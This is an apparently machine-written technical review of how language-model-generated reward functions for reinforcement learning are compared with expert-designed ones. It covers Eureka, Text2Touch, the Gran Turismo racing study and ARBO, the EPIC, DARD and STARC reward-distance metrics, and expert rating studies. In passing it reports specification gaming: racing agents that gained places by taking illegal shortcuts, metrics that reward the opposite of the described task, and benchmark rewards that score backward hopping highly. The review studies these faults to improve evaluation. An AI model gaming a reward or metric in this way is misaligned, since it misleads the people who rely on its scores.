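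The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with a mean normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% matches the paper's count of 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones. But that count includes tasks on which Eureka performed "on par" with the expert's reward, so 83% is better read as the share on which it did at least about as well.

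The 52% improvement is a fraction of the gap between the sparse metric and the expert's reward, so it does not mean 52% more successes. If the metric alone gave 0% success, the expert's reward 10% and the discovered reward 15%, the normalised improvement would be 50%, but the success rate would have risen by five percentage points.

Several tasks had extreme scores, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit reduces the effect of weak baselines but doesn't remove it. Across 29 tasks, scores of 3 on eight and 1 (level with the expert) on the other 21 would give a mean improvement of 55%. The lower limit favours the discovered rewards, because a reward that did far worse than the plain metric counts as 0 rather than as a large negative number.

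### Advantages on both sides

Eureka generates 400 candidate rewards per task (five searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates), while the expert baseline is a single reward. If experts and GPT-4 were equally good at writing rewards, and their rewards' scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a single reward would score 50 on average, while the best of 400 independent draws would score about 80. Eureka's candidates are not independent, since later ones build on earlier ones, but the example shows how much extra attempts alone can raise the best score.

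The search also selected its candidates by the same task metric used in the comparison. An expert who wrote a reward for a running robot may have wanted balance and smooth movement as well as speed. If the metric counts only distance covered, rewarding those other aims can lower the expert's score.

Two reporting choices probably favored Eureka slightly. Its main results use the best of five searches, so someone who runs only one should expect a lower score. Taking the best of ten checkpoints also benefits a policy whose performance fluctuates, and Ma and colleagues observed less smooth learning curves with Eureka's rewards than with the expert ones on the two-handed tasks. They did train new policies on the final reward, so a lucky run during the search could not carry over into the reported score.

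Other conditions favoured the experts. The learner was PPO, with hyperparameters that the benchmarks' developers had tuned for the expert rewards. Nobody retuned them for Eureka's rewards. Eureka's search reduced this disadvantage because it used the same settings and could discard any candidate that did not suit them. The resulting reward may overfit those settings.

Ma and colleagues describe the experts as active reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks, and they take the rewards to represent expert-level engineering. They don't report how many hours or drafts the rewards took. Benchmark designers need a reward that makes the task learnable, and they have little reason to keep refining it once it does. One of Eureka's experiments suggests that these rewards had room to improve. On several two-handed tasks, the team replaced GPT-4's first attempt with the expert's reward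 and let the search continue from there. The result beat both the original expert reward and Eureka's usual search on every task tested.

Their explanation is that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. This fits the design errors Booth and colleagues saw among their 30 experts. But the result could also be explained by experts stopping early. Comparing against an expert who had the same number of training runs could distinguish the two explanations.

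### Faster rotation and shorter code

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared generated rewards with a more demanding baseline. In its task, a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors rotates an object around three axes, with the palm facing up or down. The baseline is a carefully tuned reward from AnyRotate, an earlier system with the best published results on the task. *Text2Touch* kept AnyRotate's later training stages unchanged, so the generated rewards were tested in a system built around the expert's reward.

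The search used a modified version of Eureka with five language models. For each combination of model and prompting method, it produced 100 candidate rewards, tested them in short runs of 150 million simulation steps and selected one. Five policies then trained from scratch on the selected reward for 8 billion steps each. The results below come from simulation, where an episode ends after 30 seconds or when the hand strays too far from the task. Episode length is given for the best policy, and code measures are given for its reward.

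| Reward | Rotations, best policy | Rotations, mean of runs | Episode length (s) | Variables | Lines of code | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.92 | 4.73 | 27.2 | 66 | 111 | 2,576 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 5.48 | 5.29 | 24.1 | 7 | 24 | 370 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 5.41 | 5.28 | 23.7 | 5 | 31 | 211 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 5.20 | 24.4 | 8 | 35 | 317 |
| o3-mini | 5.38 | 5.26 | 23.9 | 6 | 27 | 281 |
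| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 5.26 | 5.12 | 22.9 | 12 | 43 | 994 |

Every generated reward led to more rotations than the expert's. The best one produced 11% more rotations in episodes that were 11% shorter, so the object turned about a quarter faster. But episodes lasted longer with the expert's reward in simulation, which suggests that the hand lost control less often. A metric based on holding time would have ranked the expert's reward first. On the real hand, Field and colleagues report that the generated rewards led to faster and more stable rotation.

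Halstead volume measures how much there is to read in a program. It is the total number of operators and operands times the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The expression $a+b+a$ contains five symbols, three of them distinct, so its volume is $5\log_2 3$, or about 7.9. By this measure, four of the five generated rewards are about 7 to 12 times smaller than the expert's, and DeepSeek's is 2.6 times smaller.

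A 30-line program with seven variables is much easier for an expert to check than a 111-line program with 66. But line and variable counts don't show whether each term is right or whether a missing term mattered. Some of the expert's extra terms may be why the object stayed in the hand longer.

The generated rewards also depended on a good deal of human work. With Eureka's original prompts, no model's reward produced more than 0.18 rotations per episode. Field and colleagues then gave the models a full list of variables and their types, and let the models set the size of the success bonus and failure penalty. The researchers also chose the wording of the task description after trying simpler and more detailed versions. The comparison is therefore between a reward written by an expert and rewards generated through a procedure that experts designed.

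### Racing against GT Sophy

GT Sophy is a racing agent that has beaten top human players at the Gran Turismo video games. Reinforcement learning specialists and game designers refined its reward over a long period, so it is a much stronger baseline than a reward that came with a benchmark. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match it from a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship.

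Their search did not use a task metric to choose among rewards. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter based on earlier preferences kept five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting agents in pairs, using video and driving data. A team member wrote feedback on the best agent for use in the next round. One variant replaced this feedback with comments from a language model. Another kept the human feedback but generated only one reward per round.

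For the final test, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that spent too long off the track or in contact with other cars counted as finishing last. Both limits were the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, so Sophy passed by definition. The team ran each version of the search ten times.

| Measure | Full search, human feedback | One reward per round, human feedback | Full search, no human feedback | GT Sophy | Human player |
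|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Agents that placed better than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's distance to the leading car (m) | 243.0 ± 9.1 | 269.1 ± 24.3 | 320.2 ± 3.6 | 317.8 ± 17.2 | 548.5 ± 50.3 |

The full method beat Sophy in only three of ten searches, and the distances in the last row are those of the best agent from all ten. With so few searches, the difference between three successes and one could easily be chance, but the difference between ten and three agents within the limits is very unlikely to be. Human feedback mattered most for keeping the agents' driving clean, and one of the researchers gave that feedback. The most successful version was therefore a collaboration with an expert, who wrote a few comments per search.

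The human player in the last column has played the series for more than 25 years and regularly ranks in the top 5% worldwide, but did not write a reward. Outracing this player shows that the trained agent is fast, but only the comparison with Sophy compares two rewards.

The limits in that comparison favoured Sophy, as did the training settings, which were Sophy's own. But the comparison covered only one car on one track, where the search had trained all its candidates. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had to add the limit on time off the track because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. Without that limit, those agents' rewards would have looked better than they were.

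### Newer searches compared with each other

By 2026, some comparisons had omitted the expert-designed baseline. *BEYOND SCRIPTED SEARCH* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) introduced ARBO, in which a language model acts as an agent with access to files and search tools. The agent can consult every earlier candidate, including the failures, and keeps its own notes on what went wrong, whereas Eureka passes only the latest best reward and its record to the next round. A fixed schedule outside the agent's control determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

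Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other automated searches on ten of the two-handed tasks. Each method could train on 128 candidates per task, and all used the same language model.

| Reward | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Sparse metric | 1.4% |
| R* | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

The sparse row shows that these tasks need a designed reward, but the table has no row for the expert-designed rewards that come with the benchmark. Eureka beat those rewards in 2023 and ARBO has now beaten Eureka, but these two results don't show that ARBO beats the expert-designed rewards, because this version of Eureka used a different language model and batches of four candidates instead of 16.

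In two other domains, Li and colleagues did include the environment's own reward as a reference. On traffic-signal control, where feedback on delays arrives at every step, all the search methods ended at nearly the same level. ARBO had its largest advantage in running a simulated power grid, where it scored 192.8% above the average of the other search methods. The reference there was an operator that does nothing. The task comes from a competition whose leading entries combine learning with expert rules and simulated lookahead, which Li and colleagues deliberately excluded.

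This comparison is fairer than 400 candidates against one because each method gets the same number of candidates, but the methods still differ in other ways. ARBO used about 45 times as much input text per candidate as Eureka. Li and colleagues argue that policy training accounts for most of the computation, which is plausible when one candidate takes between 23 minutes and over two hours on average, depending on the task. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) designed the method of that name to use human feedback, but in this comparison it ran without any.

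The success rates also come from the search itself, where every candidate trained with the same random seed. Each entry is the highest of up to 128 single runs, so part of it may be luck. This bias favors all six searches over the sparse metric, which had only one reward to try. It would also have favored them over an expert's single reward.

### What a fair expert baseline needs

"Expert" has meant quite different things in these studies.

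| Study | Who wrote the expert reward | Effort behind it | Rewards in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Researchers who designed the tasks | No hours or drafts given | 400 per task |
| Text2Touch | Developers of AnyRotate | "Carefully tuned" | 100 per model and prompting method |
| Gran Turismo | Reinforcement learning specialists and game designers | "Countless hours" | 40 written and 20 trained per search |

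A reader needs to know who the expert was, how long they had and whether they could revise the reward after seeing how a trained agent behaved. A roboticist may have experience with the task but not with reinforcement learning, or the reverse. A single reward is also weak evidence about experts in general. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's advantage on the two-handed tasks was statistically significant, but their intervals describe variation between training runs and cannot show how the result would change with a different expert.

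The expert should also know the task metric and be allowed a comparable number of training runs, though this could take a person a long time. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, one candidate for the kettle-pouring task took 134 minutes on average, so 128 attempts, one after another, would take almost 12 days. A comparison with 10 or 20 training runs for each side is more practical. Researchers could also plot the discovered reward's score against the number of candidates and mark where it overtakes the expert's.

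Part of the expert's work can be automated. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a reward's terms and Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning numbers when each trial takes a lot of time or compute, to set their weights. Bayesian optimisation could also tune the weights in an expert's reward. If the tuned version matched the discovered reward, the original gap came from the weights rather than from a better choice of terms.

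Researchers should also treat the rewards equally when choosing hyperparameters. Using the expert's settings for every reward favours the expert, while retuning only for the discovered reward favours the search. Researchers can spend the same tuning effort on each reward or average results over several settings. They should then run the same retraining tests on both final rewards, preferably in environments that neither side used during design. They should also report the raw returns for all three arms alongside any normalised score, so that readers can see where the expert's reward barely beat the sparse metric.

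A language model may also have been trained on the published baselines, in which case a reward it "discovers" may partly reproduce the expert's. Ma and colleagues considered this unlikely for Eureka because both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. This is less certain for newer models, since the expert rewards have been public for years. Testing on new tasks, with expert rewards kept private until the test is over, would avoid this problem.

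### What beating the expert establishes

When a discovered reward wins a well-run comparison, the search has found a more useful training signal than the expert did for that learner, environment and metric. This has practical value, especially if the search takes less human time. Eureka compared one published reward with hundreds of candidates, so its results show only that the search improved on an available reward, not whether the same expert could have done so with more attempts.

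Neither result shows that the discovered reward is of higher quality. The same metric scores both rewards, so an expert gets no credit for including an aim that the metric omits. Hazra and colleagues point out that even domain experts struggle to design rewards for tasks that are subjective and hard to quantify. The metric for such a task is likely to omit something too. When 20 people compared two of Eureka's simulated runners, most preferred the slower one, which had learned from a reward shaped by human comments.

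The printed descriptions of two door tasks in Eureka seem to contradict their success metrics. DoorOpenInward is described as closing an open door, but success means that the distance for the door handles exceeds 0.5. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, but success means a distance below 0.5. If a larger distance means a wider opening, each metric counts the opposite of the described behavior as success. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will select for the metric even when it contradicts the description, and a high score would not reveal the contradiction.

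The expert's reward may describe the goal poorly, as reviewers have found with published rewards for self-driving cars. Beating such a reward is a low standard, and a discovered reward that resembles it may repeat its faults. A discovered reward that does worse than the expert's may still be good, because the learner may have failed to optimise it.

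## Measuring how far a discovered reward departs from an expert's

Task return compares two reward functions through the policies trained on them, so a good reward can score poorly if the learner fails. Researchers can also compare the functions directly, without training a policy on either one. They compute both rewards on the same transitions (single steps from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a next state $s'$) and measure how well the values agree.

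Correlation measures agreement between the two lists better than subtracting one from the other, because it ignores scale and detects a reversed sign. Doubling a reward function doesn't change the behaviour it leads to, but its values can end up far from the originals. Reversing the sign of a tiny reward function leads to the opposite behaviour, even though the values barely change. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses both cases to argue against ordinary distance.

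### Eureka's correlations with human rewards

Ma and colleagues used correlation to check whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten the benchmarks' human-written rewards in different code. On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, they collected all the transitions from a training run on a Eureka reward, computed the Eureka and human rewards for each transition, and took the Pearson correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 when one reward is an increasing linear function of the other, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one is a decreasing linear function of the other.

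Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but scored higher, and a few correlations were negative. The average correlation also tended to fall as the tasks got harder. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their view that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different, better rewards. But a hard task also has more variables to choose from and more ways to weight them, so the correlation could fall even if both rewards were equally good.

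The paper prints two of the negatively correlated rewards. One, with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45, is for ShadowHand, where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. The program takes a dot product of the current and target orientations, which is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. According to a comment in the code, the next line keeps the result between 0 and 1, but negative products stay negative. The rotation term therefore equals 1.65 for a match with a product of −1, but only 1 for a match with a product of 1, the same as for an object half a turn out. A correct orientation still gets the highest value, which may be why the reward scored so well despite the mistake.

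The other reward, for a robot arm that opens a drawer, has a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98. Two of its three terms cannot exceed 1, while the third grows exponentially and reaches about 2,400 when the drawer first counts as open. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so a steep curve lowers it. If the drawer's position were spread evenly between closed and open, its correlation with this term would be about 0.76, even though the two always rise together. The curve alone can't make the correlation negative, so the discovered reward must also differ from the expert's in some other way.

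The choice of data also matters. All the transitions came from training on Eureka's reward, so they may include little of the behaviour that only the human reward favours.

A low correlation between the discovered reward and the expert's may come from a new idea, a mistake, a nonlinear scale, an unrepresentative sample, or potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policies are optimal.

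### Two equivalent rewards with a correlation of zero

A made-up world with two rooms, X and Y, shows how much shaping can change a reward. At each step the agent stays where it is or changes rooms, and the discount factor is 0.5. The arrival reward gives 1 for every step that ends in Y. The delayed reward gives 2 for every step that starts in Y. It rewards the same visits one step later, and the doubling exactly offsets the discount.

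| Step | Arrival reward | Delayed reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

An agent that starts in Y gets an extra 2 from the delayed reward whatever it does next, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The delayed reward is the arrival reward shaped with a potential of −2 at Y and 0 at X. With the four steps weighted equally, however, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.

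A potential of −4 at Y would lower the correlation to −0.24, about the level of Eureka's two printed examples. Two rewards can therefore correlate negatively and still favour the same behaviour. We cannot determine from plain correlations how much of the disagreement in Eureka came from shaping.

### How EPIC removes shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to be unaffected by shaping and positive rescaling. It converts each reward to a *canonical form*, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward, and then correlates the canonical forms.

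The difficulty is to remove a potential without knowing what it is. EPIC does this with averages of the reward itself:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Inside the brackets, $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. Shaping the reward with a potential $\Phi$, whose average over the drawn states is $\bar\Phi$, adds a contribution from the potential to each term of the formula.

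| Term | Contribution of the potential |
|---|---|
| Reward of the step itself | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ |
| Minus the average reward for steps out of $s$ | $\Phi(s)-\gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| Plus $\gamma$ times the average reward for steps out of $s'$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi-\gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| Minus $\gamma$ times the average reward over all steps | $\gamma\bar\Phi-\gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero, so the potential disappears.

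The step from X to Y in the two-room world comes to 0.5 under both rewards. Under the arrival reward, the step has a reward of 1 and every average is 0.5, so the result is $1-0.5+0.25-0.25=0.5$. Under the delayed reward, the step has a reward of 0, steps out of X average 0, steps out of Y average 2, and the overall average is 1, so the result is $0-0+1-0.5=0.5$.

EPIC then turns the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms into a distance, the *Pearson distance*:

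$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. In the two-room world, the raw rewards are 0.71 apart, but their canonical forms are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0.

### The transitions that enter the comparison

The distance depends on the *coverage distribution*, which determines which transitions enter the final correlation and how often. If both this distribution and the averages in the canonical form leave out a state, the reward in that state has no effect on the distance. Researchers usually collect one set of transitions and also take the states and actions for the averages from it. Gleave and colleagues allow the averages to use different distributions from the coverage distribution, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results then fail.

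Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions. An expert's trajectories cover too few of them because they follow a direct path to the goal, while random pairs of states are mostly steps that no agent could take.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for the discovered reward when people wanted the best policy for the expert's. The return it loses, as measured by the expert's reward, is its *regret*. Gleave and colleagues prove that this regret is at most

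$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\times D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the expert's reward. $K$ is at least 1, and it grows when the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. As the distance goes to zero, so does the largest possible loss. The theorem does not assume particular dynamics, so it also applies to environments that nobody has tested, provided the coverage is wide enough. A single training run can't offer this.

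But the bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway. Even with $K=1$, the theorem improves on this only when the EPIC distance is below 0.125 (a correlation above about 0.97). Shaping loosens the bound further. The delayed reward in the two-room world is twice the size of the arrival reward by this measure, so its bound is twice as high, even though the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

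There is no matching lower bound. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of which action the agent takes, every policy is equally good, so even opposite rewards cause no regret.

### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze rewards from their retraining experiment. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

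| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The rewards in the top two rows trained good fresh policies, while both AIRL rewards trained poor ones. The distances separate these two groups under all three kinds of coverage. They also tracked regret closely while the reward models were still learning. With only four learned rewards and such a wide gap between the two groups, this was not a demanding test of whether EPIC can rank nearly equal rewards.

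Mirage is a deceptive reward that matches the true reward except near a remote spot. It looks like the best reward in the table under either the expert or the random policy alone, because neither covers that spot well. Mixing the two policies reveals the difference, since the expert policy takes the agent around the wall and the random policy makes it wander off the path.

A simpler method correlates the returns of whole episodes instead of the rewards of single steps. In a task where an agent moves along a line, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while their EPIC distance was below 0.001. The first distance was large because shaping changes each episode's return by the potential of its starting state, and starting states varied in that task.

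EPIC can also detect differences that training a policy misses. In a three-by-three grid, two of Gleave and colleagues' rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but a policy trained in the grid without slipping would show no difference. The calculation can also be quick, and a rough estimate for the line task took 17 seconds.

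### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC samples $S'$ independently of $s$, so its averages include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward network has no training data for such transitions, so its outputs for them can be almost anything. The canonical form then mixes these arbitrary outputs into the value of every real transition.

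Their remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are close together. Shaping cancels as in EPIC, and the same Pearson distance is used to compare the rewards.

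Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, a simulation where an agent travels to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and Reacher, where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. One hand-written reward was equivalent to the true reward on possible steps but returned random noise on impossible ones. The team also fitted one network to a shaped version of the true reward and trained another on preferences. The distances below use steps from a random policy, and every figure is an average over five runs.

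| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted network | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
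| Reacher | Fitted network | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the fitted network, although the policy trained on the preference-based reward achieved less than half the return of the one trained on the fitted network. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances differ by only 0.014, which is too little to indicate the size of the gap in return.

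A further test in Bouncing Balls supports the explanation. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the fitted network on randomly paired states, so that its training data resembled the transitions EPIC averages over, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014. But they had chosen the network's inputs in this environment to make it vulnerable to impossible steps, so the original 0.690 shows that the problem can be severe but not how severe it usually is.

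Bouncing Balls also shows why we can't use return to decide which distance is better. The policy trained on the true reward had the lowest return in the table, probably because the true reward is sparser than the shaped alternatives.

DARD needs a model of the environment, although a learned model gave nearly the same distances in most cases. It also works badly when all the steps available from a state earn almost the same reward, as happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. The small differences between steps may be mostly noise in the reward network. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze task that Gleave and colleagues had used.

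The choice between EPIC and DARD depends partly on whether the environment might change after testing. EPIC treats two rewards as different even if they differ only on steps that are impossible today, which makes sense if a later environment might allow those steps. DARD ignores most such differences, which makes sense if the physics will stay the same. The objection about training data applies mainly to rewards that are neural networks. A reward written as code applies the same formula to any pair of states, though an exponential term like the one in the drawer reward could still give an extreme value for an unrealistic state.

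### STARC and the lower bound

Shaping and rescaling are not the only changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of policies. Suppose a robot throws a ball that lands in the left or right bin with equal probability. A reward of 2 for the left bin and 0 for the right gives the throw the same expected reward as a reward of 1 for either bin. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. EPIC and DARD do not remove redistribution, so they can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way.

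Skalse and colleagues therefore define a family of distances, the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. Computing one takes three operations:

1. Convert each reward to a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with an ordinary norm, or with a measure that stays within constant factors of one.

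One canonical form uses the value function $V^\pi$, which gives the expected future return from each state under some fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

Averaging over the possible next states removes redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping. Any policy works, even a random one, as long as the same policy is used for both rewards.

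Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Optimising one reward therefore can't do much harm by the standard of the other when the distance is small, but can do some harm when it is large. They also prove that any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so a fundamentally better one is unlikely. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

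Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. This is consistent with the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, which covers only optimal policies. The STARC definition covers every pair of policies, including the imperfect ones that real learners produce, and Skalse and colleagues argue that the older way of measuring regret misses what matters in practice. Wulfe and colleagues had not derived any regret bound for DARD.

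The example with random movement shows that no distance can have such a lower bound across all environments, so a STARC distance is specific to one environment with known dynamics. An evaluator who expects the environment to change would need to recompute it.

How much STARC helps in practice is less clear. Skalse and colleagues report that their metrics can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD do, and say the metrics take little computation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement marginal for two forms of STARC based on value functions. It also notes that estimating a value function can take about as much computation as some ways of finding a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid.

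### Closeness and usefulness in recent work

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances when a dataset already contains the true rewards. Some researchers now use a distance to train a reward as well as to judge it. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), for example, minimises EPIC distance during training. A low EPIC distance is weaker evidence of quality when the reward was trained to minimise it, just as a high task return is when a search has selected for it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares learned and true rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how similarly they rank trajectories. It uses this measure because training policies in its environments would take too many resources.

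A distance can also help show how much a search changes its rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts several Eureka-style searches into a common framework and finds that extra rounds bring diminishing returns. The paper's proposed explanation is that most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the weights rather than change the structure. It cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

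Eureka's rewards scored well despite correlating weakly with the human ones, whereas in the maze experiment, rewards close to the true reward had high returns. The maze rewards were attempts to recover the true reward, and they ranged from very close to very far. A search like Eureka's instead looks for any reward that trains a good policy, and many different rewards may do so.

### When the expert's reward is wrong

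Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. An evaluator who uses an expert's reward instead is measuring agreement with that expert. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the expert's reward is 0.3 from what people want, a discovered reward that matches it exactly is also 0.3 away. A discovered reward that is 0.3 from the expert's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 away from what people want. The evaluator can't calculate this range in practice, because the expert's own distance from what people want is unknown.

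As a partial substitute, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar rewards. This argument is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes, but much weaker when they learn from the same biased demonstrations or when one language model wrote all the candidates.

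Published rewards can give high scores to unwanted behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, using two scripted policies. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both earned rewards comparable to those of the best trained policies. A discovered reward that exactly reproduced either benchmark reward would have an EPIC distance of 0 from it and would score the hopping or the rocking just as highly.

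## Experts reading and rating the reward function itself

Measuring how far a discovered reward is from an expert's reward cannot reveal a fault in the expert's reward, but someone who reads the expert's formula might notice it. Reading a reward requires no training runs or true reward for comparison, so people can also do it when they have no task metric they trust. But it takes expert time, and experts can misread a reward.

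### Setting up a rating study

Raters need to know both the task domain and reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) recommends that clinicians help choose the reward for a medical agent, because they can judge whether keeping a patient's vital signs within a range will reduce mortality. A reinforcement learning specialist is more likely to notice that a small reward per step adds up over a long episode. Neither kind of expertise guarantees a correct reading, since many experts in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote rewards that misstated a simple task.

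Raters should see the reward function's code or formula, the meaning and unit of each variable, the length of a time step, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. They should not see training curves or task returns, which would tempt them to rate the trained policy instead.

Separate scales, each from 1 to 5, keep different faults apart.

| Scale | Question for the rater | Example of a fault |
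|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does a higher return always mean a better outcome? | A correct orientation can earn the same as one half a turn out |
| Completeness | Does the reward cover everything that matters? | A driving reward ignores passenger comfort |
| Relevance, for each term | Does this term measure something people want? | A driving reward penalises having the turn signal on |
| Clarity | Can a reader work out what the reward does? | The code uses dozens of unexplained variables |

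The orientation fault comes from Eureka's reward for the ShadowHand task. The reward program is short and its rotation term is relevant, so a single overall score could easily hide the fault.

To rate completeness and relevance, experts need a list of what matters in the task. They should write it before they see any of the rewards, because the terms they see could influence what they list. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process that could produce such a list. The process reduces a plain-language task description to a set of fundamental objectives, derives measurable outcomes from them, and uses a causal diagram to select the outcomes that will serve as reward terms. Shi and Knox intended it for writing rewards, but raters could use the objectives to look for gaps in a reward and for terms that serve no objective.

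The set should include expert-designed rewards, because an average of 3.8 means little without a comparison. Raters should not know which rewards came from a machine. Comments and variable names can reveal the origin even after the authors' names are removed, so the organisers can put every program into the same style and remove the comments, which may be wrong anyway, as one was in the ShadowHand program. Afterwards, the organisers can check whether this worked by asking raters to guess where each reward came from and seeing whether they do much better than chance.

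Duplicate reward functions should also be removed before the experts rate them. Yang and colleagues examined Eureka's candidates for Ant, a simulated walking robot, and found two from the same round that had different variable names but the same logic. Rating both would waste the experts' time and count one idea twice.

Adding two more rewards to the set can test the raters. The first has one sign reversed, which shows whether they are reading closely. The second is a shaped copy of another reward in the set, and it should get the same correctness score as the original even if it is harder to read. If its correctness score is much lower, the raters are reacting to how the reward looks.

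### The few published ratings

Studies in which experts rate the reward function itself are hard to find. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that they had found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and no written account of common practice.

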